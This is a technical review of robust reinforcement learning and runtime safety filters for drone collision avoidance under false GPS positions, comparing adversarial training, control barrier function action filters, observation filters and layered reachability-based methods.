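This reward adds a penalty for every neighbour, whereas the New York reward counted only the nearest aircraft. A neighbour x metres away contributes −0.1 + 0.0002x per second if it is within 500 m, and a further −1 if it is within 100 m. The reward also includes a small penalty for changing speed. The simulator calculates the reward from the aircraft's true positions, because these determine whether they collide.

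What the policy observes follows a rule called *R-contamination*. If s is the true list of numbers and o is the observation, then at each step

- with probability 1 − R, o = s
- with probability R, o = ξ, where ξ is the worst false observation that satisfies |ξᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ κᵢ for every number i

The limits κ are 60 m for each coordinate, 2 m/s for speed and 5° for heading. The idea comes from robust statistics, where an opponent may replace a fixed fraction of a dataset, as *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) explains. Other work in reinforcement learning, such as *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), applies R-contamination to how the world changes from one step to the next. Here the drones move normally and only the observations are false.

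R is the probability that an observation is false, with a new draw every second. It is not the share of drones under attack or the probability that an attack succeeds. A run of false observations lasts 1.5 seconds on average at R = 0.35 and 20 seconds at R = 0.95.

The error in separation can also exceed the 60 m limit, because the drone's own position and its neighbour's can shift in opposite directions. This changes the apparent gap by up to 120 m along each axis, which is more than the NMAC distance.

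### Finding the worst observation with one formula

Zongo and colleagues define the worst observation as the one with the lowest *value* V(s), the total discounted reward the policy can expect from state s. The critic, a second output of the network, estimates this value. An exact search for the lowest value would have to consider combinations of up to 36 numbers at every training step, so they use an approximation.

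1. Let δ be the change to the observation, and let gᵢ be the slope of V with respect to number i. For small changes, V(s + δ) ≈ V(s) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …
2. V(s) is fixed, so the adversary only has to make the sum as low as possible. Each term contains a different δᵢ, so it can minimise the terms one at a time.
3. The term gᵢδᵢ is lowest when δᵢ is as large as the limit allows and has the opposite sign to gᵢ. This gives δᵢ = −κᵢ · sign(gᵢ).
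4. The false observation is therefore ξ = s − κ ⊙ sign(∇V(s)), where ∇V is the list of all the slopes and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The value falls by about κ₁|g₁| + κ₂|g₂| + …

Suppose a neighbour is 200 m ahead on the same eastbound route. The value rises by 0.002 for each metre the neighbour is farther east, falls by 0.002 for each metre the drone is farther east, and rises by 0.01 for each 1 m/s of the neighbour's speed. The formula moves the neighbour's apparent position 60 m back and the drone's 60 m forward, and lowers the neighbour's apparent speed by 2 m/s. The apparent gap shrinks to 80 m, and the predicted fall in value is 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.26.

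The calculation needs only one gradient per step instead of a repeated search, so training takes much less computation. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), researchers had already used gradient signs to attack policies that play Atari games, and the value function to guide such attacks. Zongo and colleagues extended the approach to a drone's view of traffic, in which its own position and all its neighbours' positions can be false at the same time.

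The approximation is accurate when the slopes barely change within the limits. If L is the fastest rate at which they change, the error in the predicted value is at most (L ÷ 2) × (κ₁² + κ₂² + …). Halving every limit therefore cuts this bound to a quarter.

But 60 m is not a small change in this airspace. In the example, the false observation moves the neighbour's apparent position across the 100 m line, where the penalty jumps by 1. A critic that has learned this jump should show a much larger fall than 0.26, and a slope measured at 200 m may not reflect the jump at all.

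The critic's slope also jumps at some points, because its network units follow one straight line for negative inputs and another for positive ones. No finite L exists at these jumps, so Zongo and colleagues instead use a bound equal to the largest change in slope within the limits multiplied by the overall size of the limits. If the critic is a flat plane throughout that range, the slope doesn't change and the formula is exact. They do not report how often this happens, or how close the formula comes to the result of a full search.

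### False alarms instead of hidden danger

The example also shows that the lowest-value observation will usually make traffic look closer than it is, because observations of close traffic have low values. The policy therefore learns mostly to cope with false alarms, whereas an attacker trying to cause a collision would be more likely to hide a real conflict.

False alarms can still cause trouble, because a drone that brakes for a nonexistent conflict may let the drone behind catch up, or may reach the crossing at the same time as traffic on the other route. But training a drone to resist false alarms may not help it with hidden conflicts. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) draws a related distinction between training attackers. Training against an attacker that raises the safety cost protects against the most damaging errors, while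 training against one that raises the reward protects against errors that are harder to notice.

The formula also calculates a separate set of false positions for each observing drone, so drone A may see drone C shifted to the east while drone B sees it shifted to the west. A GPS error in C could not cause this, because C broadcasts the same false position to all the other drones. The simulated adversary is therefore stronger in this respect than a real GPS fault.

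### Two phases of training

In the first phase, Zongo and colleagues trained an ordinary policy and critic with PPO on accurate observations, then froze both. The frozen policy is the nominal policy and also serves as a teacher in the second phase.

In the second phase, the researchers trained a new policy on a mixture of true and false observations, with R set to 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 or 0.5. They computed every false observation from the frozen critic's slopes. Freezing the critic makes training more stable because the adversary doesn't change along with the policy. But the false observations exploit weaknesses of the old policy, and the new one may have different weaknesses. If the tests also used the frozen critic, the new policy faced the same kind of attack it had trained on. An adversary built from the new policy's own critic would be a harder test.

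The second phase adds two terms, or regularisers, to the quantity that training minimises. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) ÷ q(a)]

The sum runs over the three commands, and D is zero when p and q are identical. If a policy slows, holds or speeds up with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10% given the true observation, and 30%, 60% and 10% given the false one, D is 0.12.

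The *invariance* term is the average divergence between the policy's choices on the true observation and on the false one. It penalises a policy whose decisions change when the positions are false. The term is not enough on its own, because a policy that ignores traffic makes the same decision every time and is not penalised.

The *anchoring* term closes this loophole by penalising the new policy when its choices on true observations differ from the frozen teacher's. It is the average divergence between the two sets of choices. Both terms have a weight of 0.01.

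Zongo and colleagues tested what happens without each term:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Invariance without anchoring | Many NMACs even with accurate observations |
| Anchoring without invariance | Good at low corruption, sharply worse beyond about R = 0.5 |
| Both | Best overall |

The first result is consistent with the loophole, although the paper describes the failure more generally as a collapse of what the network has learned. The second suggests that invariance matters most under heavy corruption. Zongo and colleagues did not report a version with neither term, so the share of the improvement that comes from training on false observations alone is unknown.

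### What the robust policy achieved

Zongo and colleagues tested both policies over 100 episodes at each level of corruption.

| | Nominal policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs per episode, accurate observations | Near zero | Near zero |
| Highest R with near-zero NMACs | About 0.25 | About 0.35 |
| NMACs per episode at R = 0.95 | About 18 | About 5 |

The robust policy also kept larger minimum distances between drones at every level of corruption. At R = 0.95, well outside the training range, it reduced NMACs by about 72%, but the remaining five or so per episode would still make the airspace unusable. The gain from 0.25 to 0.35 is more relevant but modest, and 100 episodes are too few to show that a "near-zero" rate is low enough for real flights.

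The nominal policy does surprisingly well when a quarter of its observations are false, probably because errors in this model are short. A false observation can cause one wrong command, which changes the speed by 2.57 m/s. The next observation arrives a second later and is probably accurate, so the policy can reverse the command after the drone has gained or lost only a few metres.

Zongo and colleagues report only safety measures, not flight times, and the published reward has no penalty for flying slowly. The robust policy may keep drones farther apart partly by slowing them down, which would delay deliveries and reduce the number of drones the routes can carry.

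The follow-up by Zongo and Wei shows how much a degradation curve depends on the choice of errors. They used a nominal policy trained in the same way, but their adversary hid danger by making drones look farther apart and closing speeds look lower. It also blended the true and false states every second instead of switching between them, so R set the error's size rather than its frequency. Without a runtime filter, the nominal policy averaged 0.02 NMACs per episode at R = 0, 0.19 at R = 0.25 and 0.67 at R = 1.

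At the top of the scale, the two models are almost the same, with nearly every observation false and equal limits on position and speed. Yet one study found about 18 NMACs per episode and the other found 0.67. The difference could come from the direction of the errors, the 5° heading error that the follow-up left out, or differences between the trained policies. No experiment has separated these causes, so neither curve can serve as a general estimate of how a given amount of GPS corruption affects safety.

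### A guarantee that is too weak to use

Zongo and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the policy's performance can drop. The limit depends on B, the average KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities on true and false observations, and on Q_max, the maximum magnitude of the expected total reward after any command.

The proof first considers a single decision. If two sets of command probabilities differ, the expected reward can differ by at most 2Q_max times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that this distance is at most √(D ÷ 2). One decision based on a false observation therefore costs at most Q_max√(2B) on average. Such decisions occur with probability R at every future step, and adding up their discounted costs gives

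expected loss ≤ [γR ÷ (1 − γ)] × Q_max × √(2B)

The bound on the loss is proportional to R, but it also contains the factor 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which equals 100 at the study's value of γ = 0.99. At R = 0.35 and B = 0.01, the bound is 34.65 × 0.141 × Q_max, or about 4.9Q_max. Every expected total lies between −Q_max and Q_max, so the loss can never exceed 2Q_max, and the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

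The table gives the bound in multiples of Q_max. Any entry of 2 or more is empty.

| B | R = 0.05 | R = 0.35 | R = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 4.9 | 13.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 1.3 |

At R = 0.35, the bound becomes informative when B falls below about 0.0017. For a policy that holds speed 80% of the time and slows down 10% of the time, that threshold allows a false observation to shift less than two percentage points of probability from holding to slowing. The published reward contains only penalties, so the true maximum loss is Q_max rather than 2Q_max, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0004. Zongo and colleagues do not report the B that their policy reached.

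Even a much smaller B would leave a large possible loss. The penalty for five neighbours within 100 m is up to 5.5 per second, so Q_max could be about 550 based on the reward alone. With B = 0.0001 and R = 0.35, the bound is then about 270, which equals the penalty for roughly 250 seconds inside the NMAC limit with one other drone. No real flight would come near the worst case used for this Q_max, but a smaller Q_max would need its own proof.

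The bound also applies to expected reward, not collisions. The penalty for one second inside the NMAC limit is about the same as for 27 seconds at 300 m from another drone. A policy could therefore have more NMACs and still receive the same total reward by staying farther from other drones at other times.

The statement of the result also has a problem. The proof adds up the loss from choosing commands based on false observations, which is the loss that matters in flight. But the result is stated for a "robust value", which is computed as if the drones were really in the false state. A policy that ignored its observations would have B = 0, so the bound on its loss would be zero, but its robust value would still be lower than its ordinary value whenever the false state looked worse than the true one. The bound therefore holds for the loss from wrong commands, but not for the robust value.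 The simulation results do not depend on the bound.

### Errors that last longer than a second

Zongo and colleagues list the assumption that errors are independent from one second to the next as a limitation of their study. It is probably the most important one. A drone flying at 20 m/s past a 200 m row of tall buildings could have poor reception for 10 seconds. In the model, at R = 0.35, the chance that ten particular observations in a row are all false is about 1 in 36,000. Real errors can persist for much longer. Peretic and colleagues found that when the car in Columbus stopped in traffic, the receiver stayed locked on to a reflection and the measured distance to one satellite remained wrong by about 75 m.

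Deliberate attacks can also be persistent. The model does not cover counterfeit signals that make a drone's reported position drift slowly and plausibly. A policy that uses only the current observation is unlikely to detect such a drift. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink as an attack becomes more persistent.

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, studied detection instead. They simulated a gradual drift in the GPS position of one drone that had to avoid one moving obstacle. Their detector tracks the critic's value estimates over time and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. It was more accurate than the conventional detectors they tested, with fewer false alarms and missed attacks. Detecting the attack does not recover the true position, so the drone would still need another sensor or a safe way to end the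 flight.

Independent errors should be easy to detect. A false observation can move a drone's reported position by 60 m along both axes, a jump of 85 m in one second, while the fastest drone in the simulation covers 36 m in that time. A conventional tracking filter could reject many of these jumps before they reached the policy. The nominal policy had no such filter and no memory apart from its last command. Adding a filter might remove much of the robust policy's advantage at moderate levels of R, and testing this would take little effort.

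The study did not test that combination, and its only baseline was the nominal policy. It therefore shows that training on false observations helps, but not that the formula is a better way to generate them than random noise or a full search. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead trained the adversary as a second learner, in alternation with the policy, and found that a policy with memory could be more robust. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) offers another alternative, a two-player game designed for drones that have to avoid conflicts.

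Zongo and colleagues' model also leaves out delays, lost packets and Remote ID messages that arrive at different moments. In a street with poor satellite reception, these faults may well occur together with false GPS positions, since the same buildings can weaken a nearby drone's broadcast. A policy would then have to deal with position data that is false, old and incomplete at once.

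## Correcting the controller's inputs or overriding its actions

Adversarial training prepares a policy for false positions before it flies, whereas a runtime filter intervenes during flight without changing the trained network. The filter can be an *action filter*, which changes the policy's command when the command breaks a safety condition, or an *observation filter*, which changes the policy's inputs instead. Zongo and Wei tested both on simulated delivery drones with false GPS positions. Only the observation filter reduced near mid-air collisions (NMACs), even though action filters have much stronger theoretical support.

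### Runtime assurance

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce the general design of such systems.

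A runtime assurance system has an untrusted *primary controller*, which can be a person or a neural network, and a simpler part that engineers can verify thoroughly. The simpler part monitors the aircraft's state and the primary controller's commands, and changes or replaces any that would lead to danger. The safety argument does not depend on how the primary controller works, so a company can retrain its network without repeating the verification. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

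The monitor has to act while a violation can still be prevented. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. Engineers therefore distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains every state that breaks no rule now, from the *safe set*, which contains only the states from which a controller can continue to obey the rules. The monitor must keep the aircraft in the safe set. It can switch to a fixed backup manoeuvre, as the F-16's system did, or make the smallest change to the command that keeps the aircraft in that set.

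Either way, the monitor needs accurate information about the aircraft's state. If it uses the same false GPS position as the policy, it may approve a dangerous command for the same reason the policy chose it.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function expresses the safety margin as a single number, h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to Nagumo's proof in the 1940s that a system stays inside the set if h never falls while the system is at the edge.

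The modern version also applies away from the edge, where it limits how fast the margin may shrink. In its simplest form, the condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −c × h

where c is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If a gust or a modelling error pushes the system outside, h is negative and the condition requires it to rise, which brings the system back.

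Controllers that make one decision per second use a step-by-step version:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

With γ = 0.2, the margin can lose at most a fifth of its value each second. A margin of 100 can fall to 80, then 64, then 51, but it never reaches zero. A smaller γ makes the condition stricter.

To filter a command, the software finds the permitted command closest to the one the policy chose. The guarantee holds only if a permitted command always exists and the model of the aircraft's motion is accurate. Finding a suitable h is the hard part, because one written by hand may require more braking than the aircraft can produce.

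### One worst-case estimate for two filters

Zongo and Wei used the two crossing and merging delivery routes from the study of adversarial training. The drones can only change speed, and an approach within 100 m counts as an NMAC. For two drones at a distance of d metres with a closing speed of v metres per second, the barrier function is

h = d² − 100² − α × d × v

The weight α, in seconds, sets how much a high closing speed reduces the margin.

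Both filters first estimate the worst traffic situation that fits the reported positions. Because nobody knows the true degradation R during a flight, the designer chooses R_max, the largest degradation the filter should allow for. At R_max = 1, a reported position may be wrong by up to 60 m along each axis and a reported speed by up to 2 m/s. At R_max = 0.7, the limits are 42 m and 1.4 m/s, so in its estimate the filter moves the two drones 42 m towards each other and raises their closing speed.

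If reported positions put a drone 190 m behind a slower one on the same route, and it is closing at 10 m/s, the filter treats them as 106 m apart. The table uses α = 5 s and leaves out the speed correction. Including it would make the worst case slightly worse.

| | Reported positions | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 190 m | 106 m |
| d² − 100² | 26,100 | 1,236 |
| α × d × v | 9,500 | 5,300 |
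| h now | 16,600 | about −4,060 |
| Lowest h allowed after 1 second | 13,280 | about −3,250 |
| h after slowing down | about 16,550 | about −3,950 |
| h after holding speed | 13,400 | about −5,580 |
| h after speeding up | about 10,330 | about −7,140 |

The policy first chooses a command from the reported positions. The action filter then tests all three commands against the worst case and, among those that meet the condition, selects the one closest to the policy's choice. If none meets it, as in this example, the filter selects the command that leaves h highest. Here that command is to slow down, so the filter would change nothing if the policy had already chosen it.

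The observation filter gives the policy the worst-case positions and speeds as if they were true, and the drone carries out whatever command the policy returns. Because no trusted component checks that final command, the filter falls outside Hobbs and colleagues' definition of runtime assurance.

The published formulas for the worst case have two weaknesses. First, they handle one pair of drones at a time, so a drone with neighbours ahead and behind would have to shift its own position both forwards and backwards. Zongo and Wei do not explain which position the policy then receives. Second, the formulas shift the drones by a fixed amount along each axis, even when the gap on that axis is smaller than the shift. A neighbour reported 190 m ahead and 10 m to the left would move to 106 m ahead and 74 m to the right, which is 129 m away, although the true worst case is 106 m. Capping the shift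 at the size of the gap would be easy, but the paper does not mention a cap.

### Results with false and accurate GPS

Zongo and Wei tested 21 levels of degradation, with 100 episodes for each setting. The action filter made no measurable difference to NMACs or to the distances between drones at any value of R_max. The observation filter worked best at about R_max = 0.7, and the table gives NMACs per episode at that setting. The last column was calculated separately. It shows the error that remains in the distance between two drones after the correction if the false positions are off by the full limit along one axis.

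| Degradation R | No filter | Observation filter | Remaining error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 84 m too short |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 54 m too short |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 42 m too short |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 24 m too short |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 6 m too long |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 36 m too long |
| Mean of all 21 levels | 0.24 | 0.02 | |

The drones' average closest approach in an episode also increased, from 250 m to 375 m. Zongo and Wei did not measure flight times, but they expect the filter to make drones slow down earlier and more often.

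The last column suggests that the filter did so well because the simulated adversary always made drones look farther apart, while the filter always makes them look closer together, so the two changes largely cancel. NMACs were lowest where the changes cancelled most completely. Real GPS errors are not biased in either direction. When reflections make a gap look 60 m too short, the same filter shortens it by another 84 m. The reduction of about 90% was therefore measured against the kind of error that the filter was built to reverse.

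With accurate GPS, near mid-air collisions (NMACs) rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode when the observation filter was used, or from about 2 to 8 in 100 episodes. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The increase may still be real, because the filter also did worse than the unfiltered policy with accurate GPS at R_max = 1.0. A drone that brakes for a nonexistent conflict can create a real one with the drone behind it.

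Even a small increase matters if GPS is accurate most of the time. Suppose R is 0.25 on some flights and zero on the rest. Based on the averages in the table, an always-on filter would cause more NMACs than it prevents if GPS is accurate on more than about 74% of flights. Zongo and Wei suggest matching R_max to the area, with 0.7 to 1.0 for deep street canyons and 0.4 to 0.5 for suburbs. A drone could also switch the filter on only when its receiver detects poor signals, but this would need a reliable measure of signal quality.

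The unfiltered figures are much lower than the about 18 NMACs per episode that a similar nominal policy had at R = 0.95 in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, probably mainly because the two studies use different corruption models. R was the probability of a full-sized error in the earlier study, but it sets the size of a constant error in the filter study. At R = 0.25, the constant error changes the distance between two drones by at most 30 m along an axis, while the earlier model changed it by up to 120 m in a quarter of all seconds.

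Near R = 1 the errors are about the same size, but the earlier ones mostly caused false alarms, while the later ones always hid danger. A policy that usually keeps drones about 250 m apart can often tolerate a 120 m error that is always in the same direction.

### Why overriding the policy did not help

Zongo and Wei attribute this to the barrier looking one second ahead, while the policy has learned sequences of commands that resolve a conflict over many seconds. For example, a drone may need to hold its speed to pass a merge point before another drone arrives. If the barrier slows it down, both drones may reach the merge point together. The observation filter lets the policy plan the whole sequence, starting from more cautious positions.

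The choice of α supports part of this explanation. A larger α makes the barrier classify a closing pair as unsafe at a greater distance. Setting h to zero gives these distances:

| Closing speed | α = 1 s | α = 5 s | α = 10 s | α = 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 105 m | 128 m | 162 m | 241 m |
| 20 m/s | 110 m | 162 m | 241 m | 424 m |

At R_max = 0.7, the position correction can add as much as another 84 m. With α = 20 s and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the barrier would already be negative at 500 m, the range at which the drones detect each other. The action filter did worse than no filter at this setting. At α = 10 s it did about as well as no filter, and at α = 1 s there were fewer NMACs. The filter's failure therefore depends partly on how the designers tuned this barrier.

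Zongo and Wei also report that the observation filter works equally well at every α. This is to be expected, because the filter uses only the worst-case positions and speeds from the barrier, and α does not appear in the published formulas for them.

Another possible explanation is that the action filter ran out of permitted commands, as it did in the worked example. Zongo and Wei reject this because it happened in a negligible share of decisions. But most decisions involve no danger. About 65 drones, each flying for about 500 seconds, make about 32,500 decisions per episode. Two drones in a 20-second encounter make 40, or about 0.1%. The filter could run out of permitted commands in every serious encounter and the overall share would still be tiny. A better test would be how often it ran out during the last 20 seconds before each NMAC.

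### The case for an action filter

An action filter can formally guarantee that the aircraft stays in the safe set, even with a badly trained policy, as long as the filter's assumptions hold. An observation filter offers no such guarantee on its own, because safety also depends on the policy responding well to the corrected positions. Zongo and Wei accept that this difference could justify an action filter where a regulator requires proof.

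However, the filter they tested did not provide such proof. Its prediction assumes the neighbour will hold its speed, but the neighbour's own policy and filter can change that speed. In the worked example, if the drone in front brakes by 2.57 m/s, h falls by roughly another 1,600. The guarantee also requires that R_max cover the true error and that a permitted command exist at every step.

The comparison also put action filters at a disadvantage in other ways. The designers wrote the barrier by hand and added it to a policy trained without one, and the filter could choose from only three speed changes. The test did not cover the additional problems that an override can cause for a policy with memory, because this policy remembered only its last command.

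Training the policy and filter together may remove much of the conflict between them. A policy unaware of its filter may keep choosing unsafe commands and trigger repeated overrides, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They prove that a policy trained with the filter can match the long-run reward of the best policy that never breaks the safety rule, provided the filter blocks only the commands that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. During training, the policy learns what happens after each command, including the commands that the filter changes.

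Oh and colleagues tested safety filters on a simulated wheeled car in two tasks. One filter simulated what would happen just after each command and checked that the car could still stop safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and policies trained with it earned at least as much reward as policies trained without a filter. Another filter, which used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, allowed some violations.

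A car's filter can use stopping as an easy backup, but a delivery drone that has to fly at 7.5 m/s or faster can't stop. The proof also assumes that the filter works from the true state. A fair comparison for urban flight would require training an action filter and a policy together on false positions, then testing them against an observation filter, and neither study did this.

### Random changes to the inputs

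An earlier method also changed a policy's inputs during flight, but at random. *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) added a safety module to D2MAV-A, the attention-based method that Brittain and colleagues later tested over New York. The module makes five copies of the observation and adds random noise to each, up to a tenth of each input's range. For each copy, it runs the network five times with a random fifth of the units in two layers switched off, then draws one command from the results. The aircraft carries out the most common of the five commands. The idea is that a good command should remain the best choice when the inputs or the network change slightly.

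Guo and colleagues trained the policy on one layout of airliner routes and tested it on three others. The score is the average number of aircraft that left the airspace without a conflict, defined as coming within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft.

| Route layout | No module | Noisy inputs only | Switched-off units only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
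| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

Every version improved on the original policy, but the full module never beat the better of its two parts. The largest gain was in heavy traffic on layout C, where the score rose from 18.80 to 29.20. The tests varied the routes and traffic but not the accuracy of the positions, so they support the method for handling unfamiliar airspace but provide little evidence about GPS errors. Random noise is also not biased toward caution, so the vote cannot correct an error that makes all the traffic look farther away than it is.

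### Conflicting constraints among three or more aircraft

Even with perfect position data, an action filter's constraints can conflict. Suppose a drone has a fast neighbour behind it and a slow one ahead. It must speed up by at least 1 m/s to stay clear of the drone behind, and slow down by at least 1 m/s to stay clear of the one ahead. If u is the change in speed, the conditions are u − 1 ≥ 0 and −u − 1 ≥ 0. Adding them gives −2 ≥ 0, which is false, so no speed change satisfies both. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) generalizes this test by adding the conditions with positive weights chosen so that the command cancels out.

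Contradictions become more likely as traffic grows. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of commands. In their model, each drone controls its acceleration and two turn rates, so fifty drones have 150 commands to satisfy 1,225 pairwise conditions. Their conventional controller also favours keeping all of a drone's neighbours in roughly the same direction from it, so that a manoeuvre away from one is likely to lead away from the others.

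In simulations with 150 drones in two groups flying head-on at each other, 95.6% of the drones reached their destinations without a collision, compared with about 89% under two older barrier methods. The average drone spent 164 control steps with no command that met all its conditions, compared with more than 215 under the older methods. Increasing the information delay from 1 to 5 seconds lowered the success rate in this scenario from about 96% to just over 92%. These drones flew at no more than 3 m/s, so a position 5 seconds old was off by at most 15 m. At the delivery drones' speed of 20 m/s, it could be off by 100 m.

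Engineers are still looking for reliable ways to tell in advance whether a permitted command exists. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) addresses this problem. Another approach is to train the policy to avoid situations in which the safety filter might have no permitted command.

### A policy trained to avoid conflicting constraints

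*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) combines a learned policy with a filter based on *reachability analysis*, which calculates which future states an aircraft can reach or avoid. For every possible encounter between two aircraft, the software computes V, the closest they will come if both manoeuvre to stay as far apart as possible. The barrier function is V minus the required separation. It therefore accounts for the whole manoeuvre, including limits on turning and braking, whereas Zongo and Wei's barrier uses only the current distance and closing speed.

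The calculation for a pair of air taxis took less than an hour on one graphics processor, and the aircraft only has to look up the result in flight. Describing a pair takes five numbers: two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each aircraft's speed. A third aircraft raises the total to nine. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit for this kind of exact calculation at six numbers, so the filter has to work with pairs.

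Aircraft that can avoid each other in pairs can still come into conflict as a group. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, an air taxi at 110 knots meets two others. Each pair could avoid a conflict on its own, and does so in a simulation with only those two aircraft. With all three, every aircraft tries to avoid the others, but they still come too close. Researchers call such a starting state a *leaky corner* because it lies inside every pairwise safe set but outside the group's true safe set.

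Choi and colleagues define a *conflict range* to keep aircraft out of leaky corners. Beyond this distance, an aircraft can avoid another whatever the other one does. For air taxis with a required separation of 2,200 feet (671 m), the conflict range is 4,600 feet (about 1.4 km). If only one other aircraft is inside the range, the two can resolve their conflict while the rest stay clear. During training, the policy therefore receives a penalty when two or more others are inside the range and approaching. The penalty grows as they get closer and approach faster. A single aircraft inside the range does not trigger this penalty, so ordinary encounters are not discouraged.

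The researchers left the filter off for the first half of training. They then switched it on and gradually increased the required separation from zero, because a strict filter at the start could stop the policy from exploring useful routes. In flight, the policy proposes a command, the software identifies the neighbour with the smallest safety margin, and the filter makes the smallest change that keeps that pair safe.

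Choi and colleagues also tried a more obvious method, which penalized the policy whenever the filter changed its command. In their four-drone training scenario, this produced the fewest situations with several aircraft inside the conflict range, 2.7% of recorded moments compared with 5.4% for the chosen penalty. But the policy had learned to avoid overrides partly by neglecting its task, and the drones reached an average of only 1.26 of their 2 waypoints, compared with 1.78 under the chosen penalty.

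### Crazyflie drones and Bay Area air taxis

In a simulation where eight small drones had to cross paths, the layered method produced no near-collisions. Drones were too close together in 9.1% of recorded moments with a learned barrier method and 8.8% with a conventional one. All three methods had done well with four drones.

Choi and colleagues then flew three Crazyflies through two shared waypoints. The drones finished in 12.95 seconds with the layered method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. The second flight took longer because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint while others were passing, and it had to go round again. The comparison illustrates how training can affect whether a policy works well with its filter, but it covers only one reported flight for each method.

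The air-taxi simulations were harder because the aircraft could not fly slower than 60 knots or decelerate at more than 1 m/s². Choi and colleagues based the traffic on estimates of future peak demand in the San Francisco Bay Area and required a separation of 1,500 feet (457 m). Eight aircraft merged into one corridor in the first scenario, and 16 flew along two crossing corridors in the second. The table gives averages over 25 episodes. "Too close" is the share of recorded moments when aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart, so it cannot be compared with NMACs per episode.

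| Training method | Merging: travel time | Merging: too close | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and conflict penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The layered method shortened travel time by about a third in both scenarios, but its safety benefit was less consistent. It cut the time aircraft spent too close together by more than half at the merge but made almost no difference at the crossing. Training with the filter but without the penalty more than doubled that time at the crossing, so the penalty appears to be essential. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft, and the remaining violations confirm this.

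All these results depend on accurate information about nearby traffic. The filter assumes that each aircraft can determine the exact relative position, heading and speed of every other aircraft within its observation range, which is 5 km for the air taxis. The observation range must also exceed the conflict range, so a building that hides traffic at 1 km would violate the assumption even if every visible aircraft's position were correct. In the Crazyflie flights, a motion-capture system measured the drones' positions 100 times a second, and one laptop ran all three policies.

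The layered method therefore handles conflicting constraints better than false positions. A designer could add a margin for known GPS errors. If each aircraft's position could be wrong by 60 m along both axes, the required separation would have to increase by up to 170 m, from 457 m to 627 m, before any allowance for errors in heading or speed. The conflict range would also grow, so several aircraft would more often be inside it.

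## What happens when a controller with memory is overridden and takes over again

A monitor that overrides a policy must also decide when to return control, a moment called the *handback*. The policy in the filter tests kept only its last command in memory, but a recurrent policy keeps updating its memory during the override, while the drone follows commands the policy did not issue. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that such a policy often performs worse after the handback, even when the override was safe.

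### Three visible neighbours out of ten

In the simulation, one drone has to cross a flat 20 m by 20 m square to a random destination without hitting any of ten others. It flies at a constant 1.5 m/s, and the policy sets its turn rate ten times a second, up to 60° per second. The other drones fly at 0.5 m/s and change heading at random. A collision occurs when the centres of two drones come within 30 cm of each other. A flight also fails if it exceeds the time limit, which is 50 seconds in training.

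The simulator withholds much of the information:

- The policy receives the positions of at most three other drones, the nearest ones within 8 m.
- These positions refresh every 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Between refreshes the policy receives the old ones, with their age.
- At each step there is a 15% chance that all the traffic information disappears.
- The distance and direction to the destination appear for 5 steps, then disappear for 40.

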